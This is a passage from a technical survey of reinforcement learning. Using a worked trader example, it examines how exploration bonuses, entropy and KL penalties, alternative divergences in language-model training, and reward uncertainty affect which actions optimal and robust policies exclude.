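### Exploration bonuses

Many modern shaping rewards give the agent a bonus for novelty, to make it explore. These intrinsic bonuses usually depend on what the agent has seen before, and most don't have the potential form. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) says that two of them, E3B and NovelD, don't have this form, so they may alter the optimal policy. In an experiment by Burda and colleagues, an agent with a bonus for unpredictability got stuck watching a screen that showed random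 images.

One solution is to build the bonus as a potential from the start. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) does this and proves that all the action values in a state shift by the same amount. The paper describes this as preserving "the optimal policy", but an equal shift also preserves every tie and gap between those values. The proof treats the potential as fixed, however.

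Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues instead convert existing bonuses. Their method, PBIM, adds the bonuses as usual, then subtracts them all in the last step of the episode, scaled up to offset discounting. If the trader gets a bonus of 1 for travelling, the reward for either sale at the Market is then reduced by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the bonus and the reduction have a discounted total of zero. At any step, the discounted amount still to be subtracted for past bonuses is the same whatever the agent does next, and later subtractions cancel any future bonuses. PBIM therefore preserves the whole optimal set and all the gaps. The proof requires that no bonus depend on actions the agent takes later. This excludes most bonuses for "empowerment", which reward states according to how much influence the agent's future actions have. A generalisation called GRM can subtract each bonus sooner,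 after a fixed delay.

With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step of a 1,000-step episode takes a penalty of about 23,000 in the last step, which is a problem in practice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, and PBIM never scored a point. GRM with a delay of one step did better than PBIM but worse than the unmodified bonus. The paper also tested PIES, which gradually reduces the bonus to zero, so that training ends with the original reward and the whole optimal set is preserved. However, the agent's score dropped as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.

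ADOPS changes a bonus only where it would affect which actions are best. In its ideal form, which uses the exact optimal values, it lowers the bonus of a forbidden action until that action is just worse than the best one, and raises the bonuses of permitted actions until they tie. This preserves the whole optimal set but not the gaps. Suppose the trader gets a bonus of 5 for selling at the Farm. ADOPS cuts it to just under 1.7, so selling is worth slightly less than the best action, which is worth 2.7. Selling is still forbidden, but its gap has fallen from 1.7 to almost nothing, so a test with nearly any tolerance would now count it as permitted.

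The practical form replaces the optimal values with estimates for the agent's current policy. Forbes and colleagues claim that it also preserves the whole optimal set, assuming accurate values and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy when changing one action would be clearly better. But they don't compare permitted actions with each other in their proof, and when actions tie, the practical form can favour one optimal policy over another. Suppose two buyers at the Market both pay 3, and selling to the first also earns a bonus of 1. If the current policy always sells to the second buyer, the formula leaves the first sale at 4 and the second at 3, so a learner switches to the first. The formula raises the second sale to 4 only after the switch, when training has already moved away from a policy that was optimal under the original reward.

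In Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 runs per version, every version of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PBIM, GRM and PIES. The best version, which phases the corrections in gradually, also scored higher than the unmodified bonus (p = 0.038). The comparison covered one game and measured only scores, so we can't tell from it whether the trained agents avoided the actions that every optimal policy of the original reward avoids.

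## Policies with an entropy or KL penalty

Many learning algorithms maximise the reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, because randomness helps the agent explore and gives it alternatives when its first choice is unavailable. With the usual bonus, however small, the best policy takes every action with positive probability. It therefore never avoids an action completely, and we can only compute how rarely it takes each one.

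### The soft-optimal policy

The usual measure of randomness is Shannon entropy. For a set of probabilities p, it is −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one action is certain and ln n when n actions are equally likely. At every step, the agent receives its reward plus τ times the entropy of its policy in the current state, where τ > 0 is the temperature. The soft-optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of both. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, give the equations it satisfies:

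Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = τ ln Σₐ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/τ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))/τ)

To see where the last two lines come from, fix a state and its action values Q_soft. The agent chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise Σ p(a) Q_soft(a) − τ Σ p(a) ln p(a). Define V_soft and π by the formulas above. The probabilities π(a) add up to 1, and Q_soft(a) = V_soft + τ ln π(a). Substituting this into the objective gives

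V_soft − τ Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/π(a)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from π, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when p = π. The best choice is therefore π, and its value is V_soft.

An exponential is never zero, so every probability is positive. We can also see this from the trade-off between reward and bonus. Moving a small probability p from the best action to one with gap g lowers the reward by p × g but raises the bonus by at least τ p ln(1/p). The total therefore increases whenever ln(1/p) is greater than g/τ, which is true for every small enough p.

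For the trader at γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, the Market is worth ln(e³ + e²) = 3.31. Travelling is worth 0.9 × 3.31 = 2.98, while selling at the Farm and discarding are still worth 1 and 0. (The end state has only one action, so it earns no bonus.) The third equation then gives the probabilities:

| State | Action | Ordinary gap | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | travel | 0 | 0.84 | almost 1 |
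| Farm | sell | 1.7 | 0.12 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Farm | discard | 2.7 | 0.04 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Market | sell dear | 0 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| Market | sell cheap | 1 | 0.27 | 0.000045 |

At the lower temperature, the trader sells at the Farm about 4 times in 100 million, so a system that makes a billion such decisions would do it about 40 times. Li, Yang and Zhang (2019) warn in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* that a policy of this form keeps some probability on terrible actions and may therefore be unsafe.

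### Probability thresholds

A workable substitute for a prohibition is a limit δ on an action's probability. Call V_soft(s) − Q_soft(s, a) the soft gap of a. Taking logarithms in the formula for π shows that an action has probability below δ exactly when

soft gap > τ ln(1/δ).

At τ = 1, the soft gap is 3.15 for discarding and 2.15 for selling at the Farm. With δ = 0.05 the threshold is 3.0, so only discarding passes the test. To get the probability of selling below one in a million, the designer would have to lower the temperature to about 0.12.

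Ordinary gaps can't replace soft gaps in this rule, because the agent also values the randomness available to it later. Suppose the price at the Farm is 2.8. Travelling is worth 2.7, less than selling at the Farm, so every ordinary optimal policy avoids it. But at τ = 1, travelling has a soft value of 2.98 because the Market offers two ways to sell. The soft-optimal trader travels 53 per cent of the time and sells at the Farm 44 per cent.

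If we only know the ordinary gaps, we can use a stricter test. Let A be the largest number of actions in any state. The bonuses after the first step are worth at most γτ ln A/(1 − γ), so an action's probability is certainly below δ if its ordinary gap exceeds

τ [ln(1/δ) + γ ln A/(1 − γ)].

At τ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this comes to 2.37 for the trader. The test flags discarding but not selling at the Farm, even though the probability of selling there is well below one in a million.

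A limit on the probability of each action can still allow a high total probability for a group of similar actions. If the Farm has ten bins and the trader can discard the goods in any of them, each bin has a probability of only 0.03 at τ = 1, but the trader discards the goods 31 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues point out that this kind of policy generally puts more probability on bad actions as the number of actions grows. A limit is therefore more useful if it applies to the total probability of all the actions that cause the outcome the designer wants to prevent.

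### How much reward the bonus costs

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) analyse a large class of penalties in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, they subtract from the reward a function Ω of the policy's action probabilities. They require Ω to be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The entropy bonus is the case Ω = τ Σ p ln p. They prove that exactly one policy is then optimal, even if the original reward has several optimal policies. If Ω always lies between L and U, this policy's expected discounted return under the original reward is at most (U − L)/(1 − γ) below the maximum.

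With an entropy bonus, the soft-optimal policy's reward falls short of V* by at most τ ln A/(1 − γ). Its reward plus bonus is at least V*, because an ordinary optimal policy achieves V* even without the bonus. The bonus itself is at most τ ln A/(1 − γ), so the reward makes up the rest.

For the trader at τ = 1, this bound is about 11, which is useless when the best possible value from the Farm is 2.7. The actual loss is 0.52, which is the sum of the gaps of the actions taken, weighted by their probabilities. At τ = 0.1, the bound is 1.1 and the actual loss is about 0.00004.

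The loss falls much faster than the bound because forbidden actions become exponentially rare as τ shrinks. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the loss shrinks like e^(−g/τ), where g is the smallest positive gap, up to a factor that grows only as a power of 1/τ. It also proves a matching lower bound. For the trader, g is 1, so at τ = 0.1 the exponential is e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045, which is close to the actual loss. Almost all of that loss comes from selling cheap at the Market.

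### As the temperature falls to zero

As τ approaches zero, the probability of every forbidden action does too. Permitted actions behave differently. A permitted action has an ordinary gap of zero, so its soft gap is at most τ ln A/(1 − γ), and its probability is at least

A^(−1/(1 − γ))

at every temperature. With three actions and γ = 0.9, this is 1/59,049, or about 0.000017. If an action's soft-optimal probability is below this number at any temperature, the original reward must forbid it. At τ = 0.1, this test identifies selling at the Farm and discarding, but it needs a temperature below about 0.09 to identify selling cheap.

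Tied actions can end up with unequal probabilities. Müller and Cayci prove that the soft-optimal policies converge to the optimal policy with the most discounted entropy, which favours actions that lead to more ties later. Suppose selling at the Farm earns 2.7, which ties with travelling. As the temperature τ falls, the trader's choice approaches an even split between the two. If two buyers at the Market both pay 3, travelling gains a bonus of 0.9 × τ ln 2, and its probability approaches 2^0.9/(2^0.9 + 1), or 65 per cent.

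The imbalance can be much larger. Suppose all rewards are 0 and an agent must choose between two rooms, where it will stay forever. The first room offers two actions at every step and the second offers only one. At γ = 0.9, the agent chooses the first room 2⁹ = 512 times as often, at every temperature, although both rooms are equally good under the reward. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-state example with the same discount factor in which the learned policy collapsed onto one of two tied actions, which makes the other look forbidden.

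Their remedy uses two temperatures. The agent computes its action values at a temperature σ and chooses actions at a higher temperature τ. σ falls faster than τ (σ = τ², for example), so the bonuses inside the action values become negligible compared with τ. In the limit, the agent chooses uniformly among all the best actions in each state.

### The KL penalty in training language models

Companies often train language models on a reward learned from people's judgments. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and training then raises that reward. To keep the language model from drifting too far, the objective subtracts β times its KL divergence from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. In the simplest treatment, a whole response y to a prompt x counts as one action. The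 objective for each prompt is

Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

The same substitution as before gives the optimum:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, derived the many-step version, with costs instead of rewards. The entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, as long as every state has the same number of actions.

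The optimum reweights the reference, so it excludes every response to which the reference model gives probability zero, whatever the reward. If rewards are finite, it excludes no others. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, point out that the problem then reduces to the responses the reference allows. Jhaveri and colleagues give an extreme example in which the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1 and only ½ earns a reward. A uniform reference gives any single number probability zero, so the penalised optimum earns nothing at any temperature.

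Suppose the trader's reference policy chooses between the two prices at the Market with equal probability, but at the Farm it discards the goods 98 per cent of the time and travels and sells 1 per cent of the time each. With β = 1, the optimal trader still discards the goods 88 per cent of the time, even though discarding is the worst action under the reward. If the reference policy never travelled, the optimal trader would never travel either, although travelling is the only action at the Farm that is optimal under the reward alone.

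The formula also limits how far the reward can suppress a response. If rewards range over an interval of length R, the optimal policy gives each response at least e^(−R/β) times its reference probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 1/22,000. A response that the reference model produces once in a thousand attempts therefore keeps a probability of at least about one in 22 million, however low its reward.

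Constraints on average reward don't remove responses either. Latham and Moharrami maximise one group's reward while requiring a minimum average reward for a protected group. The solution has the same form as before, with r replaced by r₁ + λr₂ for some λ ≥ 0, so every response that is possible under the reference is still possible. They say that their guarantee holds on average, not for each prompt or response.

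### A reward of minus infinity

A reward of minus infinity does give an action a probability of exactly zero, because e to the power of minus infinity is 0. This amounts to a hard constraint, and it also rules out any action that risks the forbidden outcome. If losing the crate on the unsafe road has a reward of minus infinity, travelling has an expected value of minus infinity at any positive probability of loss. With a reward of −1000, the trader accepted a risk of one in a thousand, but now even a risk of one in a trillion rules out the journey. If every available action carries some risk, they all have an expected value of minus infinity and the objective can't rank them.

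Training on comparisons is unlikely to produce a reward of minus infinity. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of preferences, gives response A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))) of beating response B. If a response loses every comparison in the data, a reward of minus infinity fits best, but no finite number of losses shows that the response would always lose. Latham and Moharrami keep the estimated rewards within fixed limits, which rules out infinite values.

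A designer who can accept a small probability of an unwanted response doesn't need an infinite reward penalty. If all other responses have the same reward, lowering the response's probability from π_ref to δ takes a penalty of about β ln(π_ref/δ). With β = 0.1, a penalty of only about 2.1 lowers the probability from one in a thousand to one in a trillion. But the penalty has to apply to every version of the response, and a learned reward may miss some.

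### Penalties that allow exact zeros

Shannon entropy makes the optimal policy give every action a positive probability, but other randomness bonuses need not. Lee and colleagues replace Shannon entropy with a form of Tsallis entropy, ½(1 − Σ p²), multiplied by a scale α > 0. Giving an unused action a small probability p then adds at most about αp to the bonus, so the optimal policy never takes an action that is bad enough.

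For a single choice with action values Q(a), the solution is

p(a) = max((Q(a) − ν)/α, 0),

where ν is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is called sparsemax. With the values 2.7, 1 and 0 and α = 1, ν is 1.7 and the probabilities are (1, 0, 0). With α = 2, ν is 0.85 and they are (0.925, 0.075, 0).

An action gets probability zero when the amounts by which the better actions exceed it add up to at least α. In the example, the second action gets positive probability only when α is above 1.7, and the third only when α is above 2.7 + 1 = 3.7. If α is no larger than the smallest positive gap, sparsemax removes exactly the forbidden actions and splits the probability equally among the actions that tie for best.

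Over many steps, later bonuses also affect the agent's action probabilities. At α = 2 the Market is worth 3.125 to the trader, which raises the value of travelling to 2.81 and changes the probabilities at the Farm to about (0.953, 0.047, 0). Later bonuses can also stop the agent from ever taking an action that the reward permits. In the two-room example, the reward permits both rooms. At γ = 0.9, the first room earns a bonus of α/4 at every step, so choosing it is worth 0.9 × 2.5α = 2.25α more than choosing the second. That exceeds α, so the agent never chooses the second room, however small α is.

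Li and colleagues give a general test for bonuses that sum a concave function f(p) over the probabilities p of the actions in a state. If the slope of f at p = 0 is infinite, as it is for −p ln p, every action keeps positive probability. If the slope is finite, actions with low enough values get zero probability once the bonus has a small enough weight. Several functions have finite slopes there, including one built from a cosine. Adding any positive amount of Shannon entropy to such a bonus makes the slope infinite, so every action has positive probability again.

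In experiments on four Atari games, Li and colleagues found that Shannon entropy did worse than three sparse alternatives on every game except Breakout. The theoretical bound on the loss is also smaller for a sparse bonus. Lee and colleagues' bound is α/(2(1 − γ)) for any number of actions, while the bound for Shannon entropy grows with ln A.

Lee and colleagues also measured the share of actions with positive probability in a simulated unicycle problem with 25 actions per state. As they raised α from 0.1 to 100, the share rose from 0.24 to 0.99 under the sparse bonus and from 0.79 to 1 under Shannon entropy. In theory, the share under Shannon entropy is always 1, so the missing actions presumably had probabilities too small to register. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds e⁻⁷⁴⁶ to zero, so a zero in a program's output doesn't prove that the objective excludes the action.

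The same idea works for penalties that measure distance from another policy. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) replaces the logarithm in the KL divergence with a family of functions indexed by a number q, and finds that the resulting policies give zero probability to more low-value actions as q grows.

### Other divergences for language models

Researchers have tried several replacements for the KL penalty in language model training. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), explains one motive: under the KL penalty, models earned more reward but gave less varied responses. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, treat many of the replacements together. Each penalty is the average, over the reference model's responses, of f(π/π_ref), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Whether the optimum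 can remove a response that the reference allows again depends on the slope of f at zero:

| Penalty | Slope of f at zero | Can remove a response the reference allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (the usual penalty) | −∞ | no |
| Forward KL | −∞ | no |
| Jensen–Shannon | −∞ | no |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | −∞ | no |
| Chi-squared | −2 | yes |
| Total variation | −½ | yes |

The two penalties that can remove responses are chi-squared and total variation. With the chi-squared penalty, where f(x) = (x − 1)², a response gets probability zero if its reward is at least 2β below the average reward of the reference model's responses. If that average is 0.7 and β is 0.1, every response with a reward of 0.5 or less is removed. With total variation, the penalty is β per unit of probability moved from one response to another. The optimal policy therefore removes every response whose reward is more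 than β below the best and leaves the other inferior responses at their reference probabilities. For a single choice, the removed responses are exactly those with a gap above β.

Wu and colleagues' theorems about learning cover only penalties with an infinite slope at zero, so they don't apply to either of these penalties. Other researchers proposed the mixed chi-squared penalty to stop models from exploiting errors in the learned reward. It contains a KL term, so it removes no actions.

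Changing the divergence used in training doesn't always change the optimal policy. *f-PO* (2024) uses a range of divergences to fit the language model to a target policy, but the target is still the optimum under the usual KL penalty. The target therefore gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy does.

A standard language model can't give a response exactly zero probability, even if it is trained with a penalty whose optimum contains exact zeros. It computes next-token probabilities with the same exponential formula as the soft-optimal policy, so every token sequence has positive probability as long as the formula's inputs are finite. Training can push the probability of an unwanted response towards zero, but removing the response completely requires a different output rule, such as sparsemax, or a filter that blocks it when the model is in use.

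## Actions excluded under every reward in a set

So far the trader's reward has been a single known table of numbers. In practice, a designer may know only that a price lies in some range, or may have several candidate rewards learned from the same data. We then know only that the reward belongs to a reward set. An action is excluded if its gap is positive under every reward in the set, and always permitted if its gap is zero under all of them. Otherwise, whether the action is permitted depends on the reward.

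Suppose the first buyer at the Market, who used to pay 3, now pays some price d between 1.5 and 3. Everything else stays the same, including γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Gap as d goes from 1.5 to 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | travel | always 0 | always permitted |
| Farm | sell | 0.8 up to d = 2, then rises to 1.7 | excluded |
| Farm | discard | 1.8 up to d = 2, then rises to 2.7 | excluded |
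| Market | sell dear | falls from 0.5 to 0 at d = 2, then stays 0 | depends on the reward |
| Market | sell cheap | 0 up to d = 2, then rises to 1 | depends on the reward |

The Market is worth at least 2 for every d, because the other buyer pays 2. Travelling is therefore worth at least 1.8, which excludes both selling at the Farm and discarding. No action at the Market is excluded under every reward in the set, although almost every reward excludes one of the two sales.

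As with a single reward, an action is always permitted if all the others in its state are excluded. A policy that takes only always-permitted actions is optimal under every reward in the set, so learning more about the reward can't improve it. The trader can set out from the Farm without knowing d, but has to find out at the Market whether d is above 2.

### Rewards known to within an error

The simplest reward set contains every reward whose entries are all within δ of an estimate. Errors of this size can change an action's gap by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), so an action is excluded under every reward in the set if its gap under the estimate is larger than that.

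For the trader's original reward with δ = 0.05, this margin is 1. The bound therefore excludes selling at the Farm and discarding, but not selling cheap, because its gap is exactly 1.

Selling cheap is in fact excluded too, because its reward is at most 2.05, the reward for selling dear is at least 2.95, and both lead to the same end state. The general bound allows for an error at every future step, always against the better action. That can happen if two actions lead to separate places where the agent stays forever, but not if the process ends after two steps. If the end state is known to have reward 0, the gap of selling at the Farm is at least 1.7 − 2.9δ, which is positive for δ below about 0.59. The general bound gets worse as γ rises. At γ = 0.99 and with an error of 0.05, it excludes an action only if the gap is above 10, and none of the trader's actions has a gap that large.

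### Why ranges and corners are not enough

For a larger reward set, computing a range for each action value and applying MacQueen's test to the ranges can exclude far too few actions. Suppose two buyers pay θ and θ + 1, where θ is the general price level and lies between 0 and 3. Their payments range from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 4. These ranges overlap, so the test excludes neither sale, even though selling to the first buyer always earns 1 less than selling to the second.

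The set of all potential-based shapings of the trader's original reward is an extreme case, because the value of selling at the Farm can be any number while its gap is always 1.7. Bounding the gap directly is therefore better than bounding two action values separately and comparing them. Comparing separate ranges is equally precise only if the rewards vary independently and different actions lead to separate futures, because the rewards after one action can then all be high while the others are all low.

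When the reward set is a polytope, a region with flat faces and finitely many corners, an action can be forbidden at every corner but permitted elsewhere in the set. Solving the MDP only at the corners can therefore exclude too many actions. For example, suppose three buyers pay θ, 1 − θ and 0.6, with θ anywhere from 0 to 1. At the corners, θ = 0 and θ = 1, the third buyer pays 0.4 less than the best one, so selling to the third buyer is forbidden. But at θ = 0.5, the other two pay only 0.5 and the third buyer is the best. Selling to the third buyer is permitted for every θ from 0.4 to 0.6.

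Checking the corners of the polytope is enough to exclude action a in state s if a single policy π has V^π(s) > Q*(s, a) at every corner. For a fixed π, V^π(s) is linear in the reward, and Q*(s, a) is convex because it is the largest of finitely many linear functions. The difference Q*(s, a) − V^π(s) is therefore convex, so it is largest at a corner. Since it is negative at every corner, it is negative throughout the polytope. V*(s) is at least V^π(s), so Q*(s, a) < V*(s) and a is excluded under every reward in the polytope.

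For the trader with the uncertain price d, we can take π to be travelling and then selling cheap. From the Farm, π is worth 1.8 at both ends of the range, while selling is worth 1 and discarding is worth 0, so selling and discarding are both excluded there. The comparison policy can also be random. If the third buyer paid 0.4 instead of 0.6, a coin flip between the other two would be worth 0.5 at both corners, which excludes the third. The drawback is the number of corners, which is 2⁵⁰ if 50 rewards each have their own range.

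### The regions where each policy is optimal

If a policy is optimal under two rewards, it is also optimal under any weighted average of them, because every policy's value is linear in the reward. The rewards that make a given policy π optimal therefore form a convex region. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) describes this region by the inequalities V^π(s) ≥ Q^π(s, a), one for each state-action pair. Each inequality is linear in the reward, so the region has flat faces.

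To see several regions in the trader's world, let d range from 1.5 to 3 again, but raise the price at the Farm to 2.2:

| Range of d | Optimal at the Farm | Optimal at the Market |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2 | sell | sell cheap |
| 2 to 2.44 | sell | sell dear |
| 2.44 to 3 | travel | sell dear |

Only discarding is excluded under every reward in the set. Travelling and selling cheap are each permitted under some rewards, but no reward in the set makes it optimal to travel and then sell cheap. So we can't combine the remaining actions freely, as we could with one known reward, because they may be optimal only under different rewards.

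The set of rewards that permit an action is the union of the regions of all the policies that take it, and this union need not be convex. Suppose the two buyers at the Market pay 3θ and 3(1 − θ), with θ between 0 and 1, and the Farm pays 2. Travelling is worth 2.7 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ, so it is permitted when θ is at most 0.26 or at least 0.74, and forbidden in between.

### Listing the policies that could be optimal

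A policy is nondominated if it is optimal under at least one reward in the set. An action is excluded exactly when no nondominated policy takes it, so a complete list of these policies determines which actions are excluded. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, build such a list with an algorithm called πWitness. It starts with an optimal policy for any one reward in the set. For each policy on the list and each state-action pair, it considers taking that action once and then following the policy. It uses a linear program to search for a reward in the set under which this variation beats every policy on the list. If there is one, the algorithm solves the MDP for that reward and adds the optimal policy to the list. It stops when no variation has such a reward.

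The running time is polynomial in the length of the list, but the list can be very long. In random problems with 64 states, its length depended heavily on the number of uncertain reward parameters:

| Reward parameters | Average number of policies found | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. In a separate test with two uncertain reward features, the average rose from about 3 policies with 4 states to about 11 with 64 states.

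Oh and Kim's geometric traversal algorithm is faster because it moves from each region to its neighbours. In the example with a Farm price of 2.2, the optimal policy at d = 3 is to travel and sell dear. It stays optimal as long as 0.9d ≥ 2.2 and d ≥ 2. For each inequality, the algorithm searches for a reward that just violates it and satisfies the other. A reward with d just below 2.44 does this for the first inequality, and solving the MDP there gives a new policy, which sells at the Farm and would sell dear at the Market. No value of d is both below 2 and above 2.44, so the second inequality gives no neighbouring region. From the new region, the algorithm crosses d = 2 and finds the last policy, which sells at the Farm and would sell cheap at the Market.

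The linear programs in πWitness have a constraint for every policy found so far, so they grow as the algorithm finds more policies. The linear programs in geometric traversal don't grow this way, which makes its running time linear in the number of nondominated policies, though that number can be as large as the number of deterministic policies. Oh and Kim ran both algorithms on 100 random problems for each of several sizes, and geometric traversal was typically orders of magnitude faster.

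Another version follows random straight lines through the reward set and stops early. Test problems with 64 states, 5 actions and 4 reward parameters had about 10,700 nondominated policies on average. The early-stopping version found about 840 of them in 33 seconds, enough to compute the minimax regret to within 1 per cent. An early-stopping version of πWitness didn't reach that accuracy within 20 minutes.

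A partial list like this can't show that an action is excluded, because the action may appear only in the missing policies. It shows only that every action in it is permitted under some reward. Even the full traversal crosses each boundary by a small fixed distance, so it could step over a region thinner than that. Missing a thin region has little effect on a regret calculation, but it can make a permitted action appear excluded.

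Ties cause a similar problem. Both algorithms search for policies that do strictly better than the others, so if two buyers always pay the same, the list may include a sale to only one of them. We can fix this using the regions. The gap of a inside the region of π is V^π(s) − Q^π(s, a), which is linear in the reward, so a linear program can find its smallest value there. If the regions cover the whole reward set, a is excluded exactly when this smallest value is positive in every region.

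In a later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that the full list of nondominated policies is generally too long to be useful. They add and remove policies while gathering information about the reward.

### Testing one action at a time

If we only care about a few actions, we don't need the list. To test action a in state s, we can search directly for the reward in the set that makes its gap smallest:

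minimise V(s) − Q(s, a)

subject to, for every state s′ and action b,

Q(s′, b) = r(s′, b) + γ Σ P(s″ | s′, b) V(s″)

Q(s′, b) ≤ V(s′) ≤ Q(s′, b) + M (1 − I(s′, b)),

where r must belong to the reward set, each I(s′, b) is 0 or 1, exactly one of them is 1 in each state, and M is a large number. Where I is 1, the second line forces V(s′) to equal Q(s′, b). V therefore satisfies the Bellman optimality equation and must be V*. If the reward set is closed and bounded, the action is excluded exactly when the minimum is positive. Maximising the same quantity tells us whether the action is always permitted, since the maximum is then zero.

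Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use constraints of this kind to compute how much a policy can lose. The resulting mixed-integer program has one yes-or-no variable I per state-action pair, and they found exact solutions feasible only for small MDPs. Letting each I take any value between 0 and 1 turns it into an ordinary linear program, which had an average error well under 10 per cent in their problem. We can use the same relaxation to test whether an action is excluded. Relaxing the constraints can only lower the minimum, so if the minimum is still positive, the action is excluded. If it isn't, the test is inconclusive.

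The difficulty is unavoidable in general, even for a trader who acts only twice. Suppose travelling leads to one of n towns with equal probability. In town i, one buyer pays xᵢ and another pays −xᵢ, so the better of the two pays |xᵢ|. The reward set allows each xᵢ to be anywhere from −1 to 1, as long as c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0 for given positive whole numbers c₁, …, cₙ. Selling at once pays γ. Travelling is worth γ times the average of the |xᵢ|, so it can match γ only if every xᵢ is 1 or −1. The constraint then requires the cᵢ with xᵢ = 1 to have the same total as those with xᵢ = −1. So travelling is excluded exactly when the numbers c₁, …, cₙ can't be split into two groups with equal totals. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can find all the excluded actions unless P = NP.

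### Robust planning

Robust planning starts from the same reward set but looks for a single policy, the one with the highest value under the worst reward in the set for that policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that this is often easy when only the rewards are uncertain. For example, if the set is a finite list of rewards or a polytope, a linear program over visit frequencies finds the best randomized policy.

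A robust policy can take an action that is excluded under every reward in the set. In the earlier example, the buyers pay θ, 1 − θ and 0.6. If θ is known to be either 0 or 1, the third buyer is excluded under both rewards, with a gap of 0.4. But selling to the first or second buyer might earn nothing, and choosing between them by coin flip earns 0.5 on average, so the robust policy always sells to the third.

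If θ can be anything from 0 to 1, the robust choice stays the same, because a fixed policy's value is linear in θ and so is lowest at one end of the range. But the third buyer is no longer excluded, since θ might be 0.5. Grand-Clément's duality theorem explains the difference. If the reward set is convex, closed and bounded, the best value a random policy can guarantee equals the lowest value of V* at the start, over all rewards in the set. Under a reward where V* is that low, the robust policy earns at least its guaranteed value, and no policy can earn more. The robust policy is therefore optimal for that reward from the start, so it never takes an excluded action.

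This protection disappears if the policy has to be deterministic. Suppose the third buyer pays 0.4 and θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The better of the first two buyers always pays at least 0.5, so the third is excluded. But a trader who must name one buyer in advance is guaranteed 0.4 from the third and may get nothing from either of the others.

Deterministic policies are common where the stakes are high. In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) mention doctors, who may face liability if they choose treatments at random, and self-driving cars, which pedestrians must be able to predict. In their model, a limited number of final rewards can fall below their expected values. An efficient method for finding the best randomized policy was already known, but they prove that finding the best deterministic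 one is NP-hard, even with two steps and only one reward that can fall.

A robust policy may also depend on the starting state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an action in one state earns the most under exactly the rewards that are worst in another state. An agent that might start in either state should sometimes take this action as a hedge, but an agent that is sure to start in the first state should never take it. Whether an action is excluded doesn't depend on the starting state, because we compute the action's gap in the state where it is taken.

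The verdicts are for an agent that knows its reward, even if we don't. An agent that has to learn its reward may have good reason to take an excluded action. In another example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. At γ = 0.9, a policy that doesn't depend on observed rewards can guarantee an expected return of only 5. An agent that picks at random once, looks at the reward and then sticks to the better action gets 9.5 on average.

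Suppose the trader can pay 0.1 to ask which of two buyers pays 1 and which pays 0, and must wait one step for the answer. Asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, where 0.9 is the discounted value of selling one step later. A trader who knows the reward can get 1 immediately, so asking is excluded under both rewards. For a trader who doesn't know, guessing is worth only 0.5, so asking is better. If a designer deleted every excluded action before deployment, the trader could no longer ask.

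### Asking people about the reward

Reward sets can come from questions to the people whose preferences matter. Regan and Boutilier use questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?", where each answer narrows the range of one reward. They choose questions by minimax regret. A policy's regret under a reward function is the value it loses compared with the optimal policy for that function. They look for the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest, then ask about rewards that matter for this policy or its strongest competitor.

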